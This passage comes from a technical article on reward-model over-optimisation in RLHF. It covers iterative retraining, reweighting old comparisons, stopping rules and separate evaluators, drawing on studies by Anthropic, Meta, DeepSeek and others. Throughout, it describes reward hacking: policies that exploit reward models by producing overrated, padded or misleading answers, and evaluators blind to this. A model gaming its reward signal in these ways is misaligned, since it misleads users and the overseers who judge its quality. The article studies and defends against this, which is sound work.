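β·C is the loss from caution and ε²/β is the loss from over-optimisation. Their sum is smallest when β = ε/√C, so the best penalty is weaker when the reward model is better or when the good policy is further from the SFT model. However, C depends on a policy that the developer hasn't found yet, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Laidlaw and colleagues could pick the best coefficient for each penalty because they had a gold reward model to score the results. A developer without one would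 have to train a policy at each setting and pay people to judge them.

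## Does retraining the reward model each round solve the problem?

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons reduces over-optimisation and lets a policy improve for longer, but it doesn't remove the problem. Each round still has a point past which true quality falls, and in simulations, later rounds add less than earlier ones.

### Why fresh comparisons should help

Fresh comparisons include high-scoring responses that the SFT model rarely gives. In the earlier example of 10,000 possible responses, ten of them worthless but overrated, only about 2 in 1,000 comparisons of SFT responses include a worthless one. With β at 0.1, the trained policy gives a worthless response 7% of the time, so about 135 in 1,000 comparisons of its responses include one. Labellers would reject the worthless response in nearly all of these comparisons, and the retrained reward model would learn to score such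 responses low.

Training a policy therefore also exposes the reward model's mistakes, which labellers can then correct. But they correct only the mistakes this policy exposed, and the next policy may expose others.

Comparisons also get harder as responses improve. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic measured the reward model's accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that it fell as the threshold rose. Anthropic suggests three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Collecting new comparisons directly addresses only the shortage of good responses in the training data.

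### Anthropic's online experiment

Anthropic collected its comparisons for helpfulness in three batches, mostly using models with 52 billion parameters. The base batch had 44,000 comparisons of responses from a model that had not been through RLHF. The second batch had 52,000 comparisons of responses chosen by an early reward model, usually as the best of 16. The online batch had 22,000 comparisons of responses from RLHF policies, collected over about five weeks. During this stage, Anthropic trained each new reward model on both old and new comparisons. RLHF narrows the range of responses a policy gives, so Anthropic showed labellers several checkpoints from different rounds at once to keep the comparisons varied.

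The final reward model, trained on all three batches, matched the labellers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base batch, 70% from the best-of-16 batch and 67% from the online batch. Anthropic took the decline as a sign that the responses were getting better and so harder to distinguish. The reward model was also least accurate on the responses most like the current policy's, even after training on such responses. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time.

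Raters clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies. One used a reward model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used one trained on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each batch. All other settings were identical. Raters clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

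This is good evidence that the source of the compared responses matters, not just the number of comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that repeated rounds help. A third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling, which requires one reward model and no RLHF policy, so a single extra batch of such data might have produced much of the benefit. Anthropic also thinks its labellers probably improved during the project, which would favour the later batches.

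Retraining did not make the reward model's score a reliable predictor of human ratings either. The final reward model predicted much larger gains during RLHF than raters reported. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas raters held whole conversations with the models. When Anthropic used the final reward model to score the raters' own conversations, the gap shrank but did not close.

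Fresh comparisons also help only with the aims they cover, and the online batch had none on harmful requests. Earlier in the project, Anthropic's policies had started recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their scores on harmful requests had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Anthropic concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness, so no single stopping point would have suited both. More data of the same kind would not have solved this. On harmful requests, labellers had continued each conversation with the more harmful response, so the data contained few examples of a very good answer.

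### A prediction for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the effect of retraining. They made two assumptions. The constants a and b stay the same in every round, and distances add up, so that a policy reaches a total distance d by covering d/k in each of k rounds, each starting where the last one ended. A single round then gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and k rounds gain

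R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining each round gains b·d·log k more than a single run to the same distance. This offsets part of the loss from b, but none of the loss from random noise in the scores, which Gao and colleagues associate with a.

The slope of this curve is a − b·log(d/k) − b. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d = k·exp(a/b − 1), with height b·d.

With k rounds the peak is therefore k times as far away and k times as high as with one. With the invented values used earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.3, the formula gives:

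| Rounds | Gold reward at d = 10 | d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 41.2 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 82.5 | 24.7 |

At the same distance, four rounds more than double the gain from one. But the prediction can't hold for every number of rounds. With 100 rounds, the gold reward at d = 10 would be 16.9, and it would grow without limit as rounds were added, because the law has an infinite slope at the start of every run. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail above some number of rounds, and they left both assumptions for others to test.

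The assumption about distance is plausible when each round continues from the last policy, because d grows at a roughly steady rate in PPO without a penalty. It is less plausible that a and b stay constant. A growing pool of comparisons should make the reward model more robust, but Anthropic's accuracy figures suggest that its task also gets harder. If a and b did stay constant, rounds of equal length would add equal amounts of gold reward.

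### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterative RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing chatbots. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in place of people, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

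In the most successful version, each reward model was trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and each policy started again from the SFT model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and gold reward at a given KL distance rose. But the improvements got smaller, and for most versions they levelled off after about three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained in the fourth round in every version.

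The rounds did not produce the equal gains that Gao and colleagues' formula predicts. But this version does not directly test the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. Here every policy starts from the SFT model, so a later round can do better only if its reward model is better.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, rescaled to the same mean and spread, since an average can hide large errors among the highest scores. The two distributions grew closer until the policy's responses resembled those in the latest comparisons, then moved apart as the policy moved past that point. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. Retraining enlarges the region in which the reward model is reliable, but a long enough PPO run still takes the policy outside it.

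#### Keeping the old comparisons

The team tried training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, and on all the comparisons. All three methods did much better than a single round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at those distances with all three methods. Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

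A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons has no more data than the first round's model, so it does better because the responses are more relevant. Training on the comparisons from every round does better still, and this seems to be because there are more of them. In the fourth round, when the pool held 4,000 comparisons, a model trained on a sample of 1,000 from the pool did only slightly better than one trained on the latest 1,000. Pooling took the total past the roughly 2,000 comparisons below which Gao and colleagues' reward models learned very little, so a developer who already has hundreds of thousands may gain less from pooling than this experiment suggests.

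Combining the reward models was less useful than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores from all rounds or averaging the models' weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and using the worst-case score both came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Pooling makes reward-model training longer each round, but it still has a practical advantage because only one model has to score each response during PPO.

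#### Whether the rounds settle down

Wolf and colleagues explain why theory doesn't guarantee that repeated retraining will produce a reward model that is accurate on its own policy's responses, at which point further retraining would change nothing. The known proof of steady convergence requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, and it requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally breaks the last condition. At their β of 0.0001, raising one response's score by 0.001 would multiply its odds under the ideal policy by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

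Correcting one mistake in the reward model could therefore lead the policy to exploit another, and over-optimisation could return in a new form each round. In the simulation, over-optimisation mostly declined instead, but the test covered only four rounds with small models.

### Where each round should start

A developer also has to choose the policy that each round starts from. Wolf and colleagues tested three choices:

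- the SFT model, as Anthropic did
- the final policy of the previous round
- a blend, made by averaging the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies

Starting from the SFT model was the most reliable option, and starting from the last policy was the worst. Policies that started from the last policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of sampling comparisons, policies that started from the SFT model improved every round. The blend improved steadily on average but did not catch up with them, and its runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. The blend did considerably better with the larger reward model, and the team thinks it might eventually match or overtake starting from the SFT model.

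Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. After long optimisation, a policy gives nearly the same response every time, so PPO has few differences in reward to learn from, even if the new reward model correctly gives those responses low scores.

Stopping late therefore does more harm when the next round starts from the last policy. Suppose every round runs to d = 20 instead of stopping at the peak, d = 10.3. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, each round gains 2.0 instead of 3.1. If every round starts from the SFT model, only the final round's loss of 1.1 affects the finished policy. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, the losses over four rounds add up to 4.3, out of a possible gain of 12.4. The true loss is probably higher, because the formula assumes that a policy learns as readily in the fourth round as in the first.

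If the developer starts each round with a fresh policy, an over-optimised policy from an earlier round can be useful because its responses expose the reward model's mistakes to the labellers. This works less well if the policy has collapsed so far that both responses in every pair are the same.

The drawback of restarting from the SFT model is that each round has to cover the whole distance again. In the same example, four rounds that each continue from the last would peak at 12.4. A single run from the SFT model would reach that peak only if retraining lowered b from 0.3 to about 0.19. Developers who want the larger gains from continuing need to end each round early, as Wolf and colleagues also advise.

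### Reweighting the old comparisons

Some researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model without new human labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. The weight of a comparison between responses A and B is

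w = [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] · [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)].

If A is now three times as likely as under the SFT model and B is half as likely, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The reasoning is that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere has to make errors somewhere. Even with unlimited data, ordinary training keeps those errors small on the SFT model's responses, whereas reweighting aims to keep them small on the current policy's responses.

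The method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy on 100,000 samples. Each stage continues from the last policy, and the KL penalty then measures distance from that policy rather than from the SFT model. Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, both to label about 278,000 comparisons and to judge the results. The figures below are win rates against the reference responses in each dataset:

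| Task and policy | SFT model | Ordinary RL | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. The pattern also held when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining takes little time compared with PPO. The three stages took 653 minutes, against 549 for ordinary PPO.

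In a single-run comparison, about two-thirds of the improvement came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty, not from the reward model. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

It is also unclear how much of the rest comes from the weights. Raw weights for long responses are extreme. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, so a comparison whose responses have together become e⁵⁰ times less likely keeps about 95% of its weight. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. The team did not report retraining the reward model with equal weights, so some of the last four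 points may come just from switching to another model trained on the same data.

These policies kept improving even though each stage started from the previous stage's policy, which seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues. They probably kept improving because they had not deteriorated before each switch. The KL coefficient was 0.05 in most runs, 500 times the value Wolf and colleagues used, and in the main summarisation experiment ordinary PPO levelled off rather than collapsing. The gains still shrank, with a win rate of 68.6% after two stages, 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

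According to Gao and colleagues' formula, a run should be split into as many rounds as possible, but in the experiment, rounds of 25,000 or 50,000 samples ended with lower gold reward than rounds of 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is PPO's value network, which has to start again with each new reward model and is inaccurate at first.

Reweighting can't add information that the comparisons lack. If one of the ten worthless responses appears in none of them, no choice of weights will correct its score. The method also requires the probability of each response under the policy that generated it, which a developer may not have for comparisons from other sources.

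### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

A developer can also search for the reward model's mistakes directly instead of waiting for policy training to expose them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide this search. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, REFORM generates text from a policy trained on the preference data. At each step, it considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and chooses mainly by which gives the lowest reward score, with a further term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, it trains a policy on the same comparisons with the labels reversed and chooses tokens that raise the score.

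The method starts with the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model fits best, because earlier work suggested that these influence it most. If a new good response scores below the original rejected one, or a new bad response scores above the original preferred one, the method adds the pair to the training data with the correct label. This enlarged two safety datasets by about 10% each, from 42,537 to 46,790 comparisons and from 73,907 to 81,297.

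Reward models retrained on the larger datasets were, on average, less easily misled when another language model padded the test responses or repeated and misspelled harmful words in them. They did slightly worse when the other model put harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test comparisons, so the drops amount to 3 and 9 comparisons and could easily be chance.

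As in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, Pathmanathan and Huang got the best results by training a new reward model on old and new comparisons together. When they trained the existing reward model further on the new comparisons alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to its internal representation raised this only to 52.3%.

No person checks REFORM's new labels. The method assumes that a policy trained on the preferences gives good responses and that one trained on reversed preferences gives bad ones. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this assumption with two LLM judges and suggest that people could label the new pairs instead. REFORM was also better at finding good responses that the reward model underrated than bad ones it overrated, although a policy gains far more by exploiting the overrated ones. Considering more than five tokens at each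 step uncovered more overrated responses but made the text less readable.

Policies trained on the corrected reward model were about as harmless as those trained on the original, or slightly more so, whether the team used best-of-16, PPO or DPO. The PPO run used early stopping, and Pathmanathan and Huang did not measure how true quality changed as optimisation continued. Their results support the claim that the corrected reward model is more robust, but do not show whether a developer could train against it for longer.

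## Can the reward model itself say when to stop?

The proxy reward can't show when to stop, because it rises both before and after the peak in true quality. A reward model's scores are still informative within the range where a developer has checked them against people's choices, and developers can use the next round's reward model to partly check this round's policy. Many developers also limit in advance how long a policy trains against a reward model.

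### Two runs with identical scores

Imagine two PPO runs in which the proxy reward rises by 1 point for each unit of d, the square root of the KL distance. Gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law with a = 1 in both, but b is 0.3 in run A and 0.4 in run B, whose reward model makes worse mistakes:

| d | Proxy reward, both runs | Gold reward, run A | Gold reward, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
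| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

True quality peaks at about d = 10.3 in run A and d = 4.5 in run B, but the proxy reward and the KL distance are the same in both runs at every step. Any rule that uses only these two numbers therefore stops both runs at the same point. Stopping both at run A's peak loses more than half of run B's best gain, and stopping both at run B's peak loses a fifth of run A's best gain.

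Waiting for the score to level off doesn't help in deciding when to stop. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, both runs settle at d = 10, where the penalised objective is highest. Run A is then close to its peak, while run B is well past its own. The position of the plateau depends on β and the proxy reward, which are the same in both runs.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if its values look normal during the failure and no other signal raises an alarm. The blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable check exists but nobody has set it up. Bajaj classes over-optimisation in RLHF as structural, since the reward rises and the KL distance stays within its limit while quality falls. That is correct if the reward and KL curves are the only signals, as in the two runs above. In most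 projects, though, the blindness is incidental, because the developer can also pay people to read a sample of the policy's responses.

The paper classifies known failures and reports no new RLHF experiment. Another of its examples is a bug in TRL, a popular open-source training library, whose code miscalculated a correction to the KL term. Loss and reward looked normal in affected runs, so a normal reward curve does not prove that the training code is correct. A contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification.

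### New prompts and new evaluators

Developers often score a policy on held-out prompts, which it has not trained on. This tests whether the policy's improvement carries over to new prompts, but not whether the policy is exploiting the reward model. Detecting this exploitation requires a held-out evaluator, a judge of quality that supplies no training signal.

Anthropic's online policies show how far the two tests can differ. On held-out prompts, the reward model's scores predicted much larger gains than raters reported. To find the cause, Anthropic recalculated the policies' progress without the size of the score differences, counting only which response the reward model scored higher in each of the raters' comparisons (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The result was about the same, so the overestimate came at least partly from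 the reward model scoring different responses higher than the ones raters preferred, and not only from exaggerated margins.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent project that used held-out prompts in a similar way. A team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, with RLHF last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit how long the policy trained on it. Every five iterations, they measured the reward model's score on prompts from a chat benchmark, Arena-Hard v2, as an "external diagnostic". The prompts were external, but the scores came from the same 8-billion-parameter reward model that supplied the training reward. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

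That checkpoint was better than the model that entered the stage. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, its win rate against an old version of GPT-4 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. These results are good evidence that the run didn't go badly wrong before iteration 29. They don't show that iteration 29 was the best place to stop, because Chang and colleagues report judged win rates only for the start of the stage and the released checkpoint. They also don't explain in their account of the stage why they chose that iteration.

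In the team's trial runs on prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team found this decline through benchmarks, since the reward curve didn't show it, and switched to simpler prompts that the reward model could score more reliably.

### How Meta chose between versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is one of the fullest public accounts of a team using reward models to choose between policies. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, in weekly batches, and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5, and gathered comparisons of answers from the latest policies before each new round. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a policy on its own highest-scoring answers.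 After that it added PPO.

The PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, which took roughly 18 to 37 hours for the largest model (70 billion parameters). The objective included a KL penalty, and the team used evaluations on held-out prompts to stop runs early. They don't say what scored the answers to those prompts. If they used the same reward models as in training, the evaluations could detect poor generalisation but not over-optimisation.

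Each round produced several candidate models. To save time and money, the team first compared them using scores from the latest reward models, and asked people to evaluate only the major versions. They acknowledged the risk, citing Goodhart's law. As a check, three annotators rated a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched their ratings well overall. The team also scored the policies with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open-source preference data, to see whether it disagreed with their own. Finally, they sampled responses from both the old and the new model in the next round of annotation, so that labellers' choices would reveal any decline at no extra cost.

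Touvron and colleagues reported no divergence between the general reward model and their own, and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. This is only weak evidence that the scores would have revealed over-optimisation. Meta's own reward models had also been trained partly on open-source preference data, so they may have shared mistakes with the general one. The short runs, the KL penalty and the fresh comparisons may also have kept the policies from reaching the peak, in which case there was no divergence to detect.

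The choice of judge affected how good the models looked. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and rated the two equal 31.5% of the time, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

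Over-optimisation would appear as a gap between the reward models' scores and GPT-4's judgements that widens as training continues. A smaller lead under GPT-4 is not enough to show it, because Meta's reward models learned from labellers who followed Meta's guidelines and so might have favoured Meta's models by the same amount in every version.

The team found at least one decline by reading the models' answers. V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, even though the models were improving overall. Until then, each version had trained only on samples from the version before it. The problem went away when the team added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. A decline like this is easy to miss in an average score, because few prompts ask for a poem.

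Reward models are also least accurate when two responses are close in quality, as responses from neighbouring checkpoints usually are. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with labellers 80.7% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Although Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the policy, choosing a checkpoint depends more on the close ones. Averaging scores over many prompts reduces random error, but not a consistent bias towards, say, longer answers.

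### The range where the score is informative

Anthropic tested whether the difference between two responses' scores correctly predicted how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. The predictions were very accurate for reward models trained only on helpfulness, and slightly underconfident for those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic concluded that a developer can trust a policy's reward if its responses score within the range covered by such a test. The test gives no such assurance beyond that range, and accuracy was already falling among the highest-scoring pairs.

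This suggests a stopping rule that needs no new labels:

1. Score the responses in a set of held-out comparisons.
2. Take the pairs in which both responses score above some threshold, and measure how often the reward model agrees with the labellers.
3. Raise the threshold until agreement falls clearly below what the score differences predict. This is the top of the trusted range.
4. During training, stop when more than a chosen share of the policy's responses score above it.

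The third step uses predicted agreement because high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. If two responses score 3.2 and 3.0, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts only 55% agreement, so observed agreement of 55% doesn't indicate a fault. The zero point of the scores can also differ between prompts, so it is safer to measure each score relative to the score of an SFT response to the same prompt.

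Suppose the scores in the comparison data follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trusted range ends at 2.3, which is higher than 99% of those scores. If the policy's scores have the same spread, a developer who stops when 10% of its responses score above 2.3 will stop at an average of about 1.0. But RLHF often makes responses more alike. If it has halved the spread of the scores, the average can reach 1.7 before the developer stops.

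This rule would have flagged Anthropic's early policies for their scores on harmful requests, but stopping the whole run would have given up further gains in helpfulness. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A developer could do the same whenever the scores for one kind of prompt leave the trusted range.

The rule can stop a run too early, because a policy that writes better answers than any in the data should score above them. It can also miss over-optimisation that keeps most scores within the range. In the example above, a policy could add a pointless apology to every response and gain 0.9 points each time. Only about 8% of its responses would score above 2.3, so training would continue.

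The underlying problem is that the test covers responses from earlier policies, and a new policy can reach the same scores in a different way. Anthropic's reward model chose correctly on 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but in three of them it strongly preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst of the three, Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, whereas the reward model had trained only on responses from language models.

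MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had a similar experience with its M1 model. It used a generative reward model, a language model that judges answers in writing, and tested it for bias toward longer answers before training. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), such tests often failed to prevent the bias from affecting the policy once reinforcement learning began. The company therefore monitored response length throughout training, checked whether longer answers came with better results, and made adjustments.

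Scores that leave the trusted range are therefore a good reason to collect new comparisons, but they don't mark the peak in true quality.

### Limits set in advance

A KL budget ends a run when the policy reaches a set distance from its starting point. This can work for repeated runs with the same method and reward model, because gold reward peaked at consistent distances in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But someone has to measure the peak first. In iterative RLHF, the reward model changes each round. Wolf and colleagues found that later rounds had higher gold reward at the same distance, so a budget from the first round may end later runs too early.

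A KL penalty does not guarantee that the policy stays within such a budget. Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001, and the KL distance was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and Anthropic thought it might be unnecessary. Holding the policy back more firmly isn't always better either. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping early when an outlier detector gave a warning produced a better policy than using a KL penalty.

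The measured distance also depends on the reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model with a KL penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Suppose a policy moves 10 nats from its reference in each of five such periods, always in the same direction. The values of d, the square root of the KL divergence, add up, so the policy ends about 250 nats from where it started, though the measured distance never exceeds 10 nats. Replacing the reference lets a policy keep improving over a long run, but a developer who does this needs to record the distance from the original model separately.

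DeepSeek also capped the number of steps that used a preference reward, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. The final stage of reinforcement learning for R1 had 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used rewards from preference-based models, alongside rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. For its earlier R1-Zero model, DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models because they were vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training and took a lot of compute to retrain.

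The evidence for the cap is a run in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. This shows that the reward can improve while the policy gets worse at something important. But the run doesn't measure over-optimisation directly, because the reward model scored helpfulness and nobody reported how people rated the answers. Training on general questions may have weakened the policy's programming even if its general answers were improving. *DeepSeek-R1* also doesn't explain why the limit was 400 steps rather than 200 or 800.

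A step limit is hard to transfer to another project. DeepSeek's 400 steps and 400 of Meta's PPO iterations each amount to about 205,000 responses, but DeepSeek updated the policy once every 512 responses and Meta once every 64, so Meta's policy received eight times as many updates. In addition, a preference model scored only some of DeepSeek's responses.

A fixed limit also stops healthy runs along with over-optimising ones. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing service on which 60% of RLHF runs over-optimised and the rest kept improving to the end. Stopping every RLHF run halfway caught all the over-optimising runs, but 43% of the runs it stopped were healthy. It also stopped the over-optimising runs too early, because their quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through.

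Stopping when the training loss plateaued did no better in the simulation. It caught 38% of the over-optimising runs, and again 43% of the runs it stopped were healthy. The simulated loss was set to level off at a similar point in both kinds of run, so this result follows largely from the design. It illustrates the harm of relying on a signal that is similar in both kinds of run, but doesn't show how often real runs behave this way.

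### Checks between rounds

In iterative RLHF, the reward model is retrained after each round. The latest policy was not trained against this new model, so the new model's scores can partly show where the last run should have stopped.

For example, suppose the first reward model overrates lists, and the first policy gradually learns to turn every answer into one. Labellers reject many of these answers, and the second reward model learns to score them lower. If the developer scores the saved checkpoints from the first run with the second reward model, the scores should rise at first and fall once the policy overuses lists. The developer can go back to the best checkpoint, or use its KL distance as a rough and probably cautious guide for the next run.

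The check works only in one direction. Once the second policy starts training on the second reward model, that model's score has the same weakness as the first one's. The first reward model can't check the second policy either. Its score would fall because the second policy dropped the lists, so a lower score might mean that the policy had improved.

Even for the earlier policy, the new reward model is only partly independent of the old one, because they usually share pretraining and many comparisons. If labellers also like lists, neither reward model will reveal the problem.

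Labellers' choices can show whether a new model beats an old one without relying on any reward model. Meta samples responses from both old and new models, which gives a direct win rate between them from comparisons that the next reward model needs anyway. Anthropic similarly showed labellers responses from several checkpoints at once. If a developer spreads 20,000 comparisons evenly over five checkpoints, each of the ten pairs gets 2,000, which is enough to detect a win rate about 2 percentage points away from 50%, at two standard errors.

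These win rates can also show when to stop adding rounds. The average scores from different rounds don't share a zero point, but a developer can always measure how often labellers prefer the new policy to the previous one. Comparing the new policy with an even older one also helps, since small wins don't necessarily add up. Anthropic points out that if A beats B and B beats C by 2 points each, A's lead over C may well be less than 4. Each round's policy could therefore narrowly beat its predecessor, yet the latest could be little better than the one from several rounds earlier.

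## Can a separate evaluator say when to stop?

A separate evaluator can show when to stop if it makes different mistakes from the training reward model and its scores are precise enough to reveal a decline in quality. The cheapest evaluators tend to share the most mistakes with the reward model. Any evaluator also becomes less trustworthy as a developer uses it to make more choices.

### Two reward models from one dataset

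Anthropic tested a simple form of separate evaluator in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It split its human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. The first model supplied the reward for training a policy, and the second only scored the policy's responses. The two models' scores had no common zero point, so Anthropic subtracted from each model's scores that model's average on a separate set of several thousand samples.

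The training and held-out reward models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model's scores were higher. Anthropic repeated the test with seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that the scores stayed close for longer when the reward models were larger. Policies that trained against small reward models eventually got poor scores from the largest held-out model.

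The training and held-out scores can diverge well before quality peaks. Suppose the training reward model's only errors are random noise and, as in the earlier example, 80% of each gain in score is real. When the training score has risen by 5 points, the held-out score has risen by 4 on average, and further training would still improve the policy. The gap between the scores measures how inflated the training score is. A fall in the held-out score is better evidence that the policy is getting worse.

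Anthropic itself objects that the two reward models may fail in the same ways. Both learned from the same pool of labellers, who compared responses from the same language models. Suppose a policy gains 3 points by writing longer answers, which both reward models overrate, and 1 point from an error that only the training reward model makes. The training score rises by 4 and the held-out score by 3, although the answers are no better. The 1-point gap reflects only the mistake that the models don't share. In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, the errors of two reward models had a correlation of about 0.56, so shared mistakes could easily make up the larger part of the error.

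A held-out reward model with different pretraining and data should share fewer mistakes with the reward model being optimised. Meta took a step in this direction with a second, more general reward model for Llama 2.

Splitting the data also weakens the training reward model. A formula that Anthropic fitted to its helpfulness data implies that halving the number of comparisons lowers its accuracy by about 1 percentage point. A developer could avoid this loss by using the split only to find a stopping point, then training a new reward model on all the data and repeating the run. The old stopping point would probably be a little early for the new run, because reward models trained on more data generally withstand more optimisation.

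### Judges, benchmarks and people

The main alternatives differ in how many mistakes they share with the training reward model and in how much they cost. The delays here are rough:

| Evaluator | Mistakes shared with the training reward model | Cost per checkpoint | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from the other half of the data | Many | One extra score per response | Almost none |
| Reward model with other data and pretraining | Fewer | One extra score per response | Almost none |
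| LLM judge | Some, such as a preference for length | At least one judge call per response | Minutes to hours |
| Benchmark with known answers | Few, but it may test other skills | Generating and checking answers | Minutes to hours |
| Human comparisons | Those that labellers make themselves | Often thousands of judgements | Days or weeks |

An evaluator can't reveal a flaw in anything it shares with the training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a panel of three strong judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) whose scores were not used as a reward. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed. On medical and scientific answers, each judge agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge. A gap between their scores therefore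 shows that the policy is exploiting the training judge's mistakes, but it can't show that a rubric omits something important.

Yang and colleagues also recorded the share of criteria that their training judge marked as met but their stronger judge rejected. This can be more useful than the gap in total scores, because a developer can read the disputed criteria and see what the policy is doing to satisfy the training judge.

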